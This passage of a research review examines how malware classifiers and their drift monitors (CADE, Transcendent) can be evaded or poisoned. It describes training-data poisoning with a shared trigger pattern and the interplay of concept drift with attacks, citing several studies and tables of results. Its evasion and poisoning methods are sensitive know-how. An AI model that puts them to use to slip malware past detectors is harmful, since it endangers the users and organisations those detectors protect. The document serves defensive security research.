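The sample that CADE flags gets the highest possible p-value from Transcendent, because every harmless training file lies closer to the boundary than it does. Transcendent also checks whether the sample resembles any other class, by multiplying the p-value for the predicted class by one minus the highest p-value for the other classes. Both altered samples lie on the harmless side of the boundary and don't resemble malware, so this second check leaves their scores unchanged.

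Against Transcendent, large alterations designed to fool a classifier could achieve higher combined success than those designed to fool an autoencoder. With CADE, the result was reversed. Transcendent measures a file's position relative to the classifier's decision boundary, so moving a file further past the boundary never makes it look suspicious. The same measure would also miss natural drift that carries files deeper into the harmless side, away from all known examples.

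The attacks' success depended on the latent space as well as the measure. On BODMAS, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the classifier's own features instead of CADE's latent space. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to CADE's contrastive loss, which is designed to put a wide gap between malware and harmless files. A classifier needs only enough separation to label them correctly, so an attacker has less distance to cover in its feature space.

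Acharya and Zhang (2026) found in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* that attackers can also prevent monitors for drift in a classifier's outputs from raising alarms.

### Poisoned training data

A drift monitor gives an attacker another way to influence the classifier, because the samples it flags often become training data once an analyst has labelled them. In the Toronto study, the attacker submitted harmless files that all contained the same unusual pattern, and the analyst correctly labelled them harmless. After the models were retrained, the attacker added the pattern to malware, hoping that the models had learned to associate it with harmless files.

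This attack would get its pattern into the training data even if an analyst labeled every sample correctly, so it doesn't depend on CADE's known weakness, its reliance on clean labels.

Poisoning was very effective against the classifier alone. On BODMAS, 100 poisoned files were enough for the pattern designed against a stand-in classifier to succeed every time. Those files made up about 0.3% of the training set, which had roughly 35,000 samples after the researchers repeated malware samples to balance the two classes. On AndroZoo, the success rate was above 99% with 500 files, the smallest number tested.

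With CADE in place, adding more poisoned files could make the attack less successful. Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute this to the reconstruction term in the training loss. The poisoned files share a pattern but differ in other ways, and the decoder can rebuild them accurately only if the encoder gives them different latent representations. Because there is limited room near the harmless centroid, the encoder learns to place files with the pattern further from the centroid as the number of poisoned files grows, and this also moves malware that contains the pattern.

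For example, suppose the decoder can tell apart at most ten poisoned files near the centroid. If the attacker adds five, they all fit there, and malware with the same pattern may land among them. If the attacker adds fifty, the encoder has to place most of them farther away, and the pattern becomes associated with a region that CADE treats as unusual. Real latent spaces have no such fixed limit, but in a smaller space the encoder has to start placing files farther away after fewer have been added.

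Here the researchers did measure latent distances. The table shows the average distance of the attacker's malware from the harmless centroid, first with the fewest poisoned files (100 on BODMAS and 500 on AndroZoo) and then with the most (1,000 and 4,000). Each column is for a different stand-in model that the attacker used to design the pattern.

| Data and size of CADE's latent space | Classifier | Larger autoencoder | Smaller autoencoder |
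|---|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.05 → 1.78 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| BODMAS, 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.15 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| AndroZoo, 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.97 → 2.18 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| AndroZoo, 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.35 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The distance grew in seven of the twelve cases and shrank in five. On BODMAS, it grew only in the smaller latent space, which is consistent with the explanation. On AndroZoo, the increases were bigger in the larger latent space, which fits the explanation less well, although AndroZoo files have about seven times as many features to reconstruct. With patterns designed against a classifier, the distance fell in three of four cases. Crowding near the centroid may therefore partly explain why more poisoning can backfire, but it is not a general rule.

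The AndroZoo rows also help to explain why patterns designed against an autoencoder did much worse there than patterns designed against a classifier. Yang, Lie and Papernot argue that the autoencoder patterns steer poisoned files towards the already crowded area around the harmless centroid. Malware with those patterns ended up roughly twice as far from the centroid. Aiming for the centroid had helped in evasion, when CADE's latent space was fixed, but poisoning changes the latent space.

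This finding suggests that the reconstruction term has the unexpected benefit of making some poisoning attacks harder, through the decoder's influence on the encoder, even though CADE scores samples without the decoder. The benefit isn't dependable, because the attacker can submit fewer files, just as an evading attacker can make a smaller alteration. BODMAS shows that a small number of files can be enough to compromise the classifier completely.

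The experiments simplify retraining in the attacker's favour. The researchers added only poisoned files to the training set, to isolate the effect of poisoning. In practice, an attacker's files would compete with genuine drift for the analyst's attention, and only those CADE ranked highly would get in. The new training set would also include recent malware and harmless files, which could change how the encoder arranges its classes.

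### When drift and attacks coincide

These tests mostly treat an attack as a departure from otherwise stable data, but a deployed classifier faces attacks and natural drift at the same time. CADE measures only where a sample lies, so its results can be similar for both and don't identify the cause of the shift.

Drift could make an attack easier by moving malware closer to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a trojan lies 2 units inside the malicious side and an attacker can move it by only 1, so the attack fails. If versions developed two years later lie within 0.5 units of the boundary, the classifier still labels them correctly, but the same alteration now succeeds. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) proposes this as one possible reason that classifiers become more vulnerable with age.

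The study used Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven kinds of classifier. It trained each classifier either on a single year of data or on all the data up to a given year, then tested it on later years with and without adversarial alterations. One set of features described what an app declares, such as its permissions, and another counted the system calls it makes while running. The table gives accuracy in later years under FGSM, the one-step attack from the MagNet experiments, adapted to app features.

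| Apps and features | One training year: unaltered | One training year: altered | All earlier years: unaltered | All earlier years: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator, declared | 80.7% | 49.8% | 82.7% | 56.3% |
| Emulator, system calls | 74.3% | 72.8% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| Real phones, declared | 86.1% | 59.6% | 87.4% | 61.5% |
| Real phones, system calls | 78.2% | 77.3% | 69.3% | 66.6% |

Accuracy under attack fell further below its training-year level as the gap between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between the length of the gap and the loss of accuracy was 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that every longer gap brought a larger loss. With system calls, the alterations reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, so ordinary drift must account for most of the loss, and the correlation alone doesn't show that the attack became more powerful. The declared features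 give better evidence of an interaction between drift and the attack, because in several of those tests accuracy under attack fell faster than accuracy on unaltered apps.

Retraining on all earlier years helped classifiers that used declared features, although the altered apps still caused many errors. It reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used system calls by 9 to 16 points, with or without an attack. Old data can teach a classifier patterns that no longer hold, so adding more of it may not help.

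The study altered lists of features without building working apps, so it doesn't show how often real malware would succeed. A second attack in the same experiments had almost no effect, mainly because rounding its changes to valid feature values removed most of them. Its low success rate is therefore not evidence that the classifier is robust.

None of these classifiers had a drift monitor, and drift could make adversarial samples either harder or easier for one to detect. If drift has already moved a trojan close to the classifier's decision boundary, the attacker needs a smaller alteration, which is harder for CADE to detect. But drift may also have moved the trojan away from its family's centroid, in which case CADE could flag it before anyone alters it. The outcome would depend on whether the changes that affect the classifier's decision are also large in CADE's latent space.

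Drift can also make an attack backfire. In *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024) considered an attacker who tries to evade a network intrusion detector without knowing that drift has already weakened it. They modified real malicious traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers and tested 48 detectors, over eight days in one case and four years in another. The modifications lowered detection rates under drift, but some backfired. One possible explanation is that drift had already made the original traffic look harmless to the detector, and the modification made it look suspicious again.

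Adapting a detector to drift doesn't necessarily protect it from attacks. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a Windows malware detector that adapts to each new month using only a few labelled samples. An attacker with full access to the detector who could alter its input features directly succeeded every time. A more realistic attacker, who saw only the detector's scores and had to keep the malware working, succeeded 13% of the time.

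Training on adversarial samples reduced these success rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1%, but a detector trained to resist one attack gained no protection from the other. Resisting the first attack required adversarial versions of both older and newer samples, while newer ones were enough for the second. Adding older ones lowered the second attack's success rate only slightly further and reduced the detector's ability to find ordinary malware by 32% to 44%.
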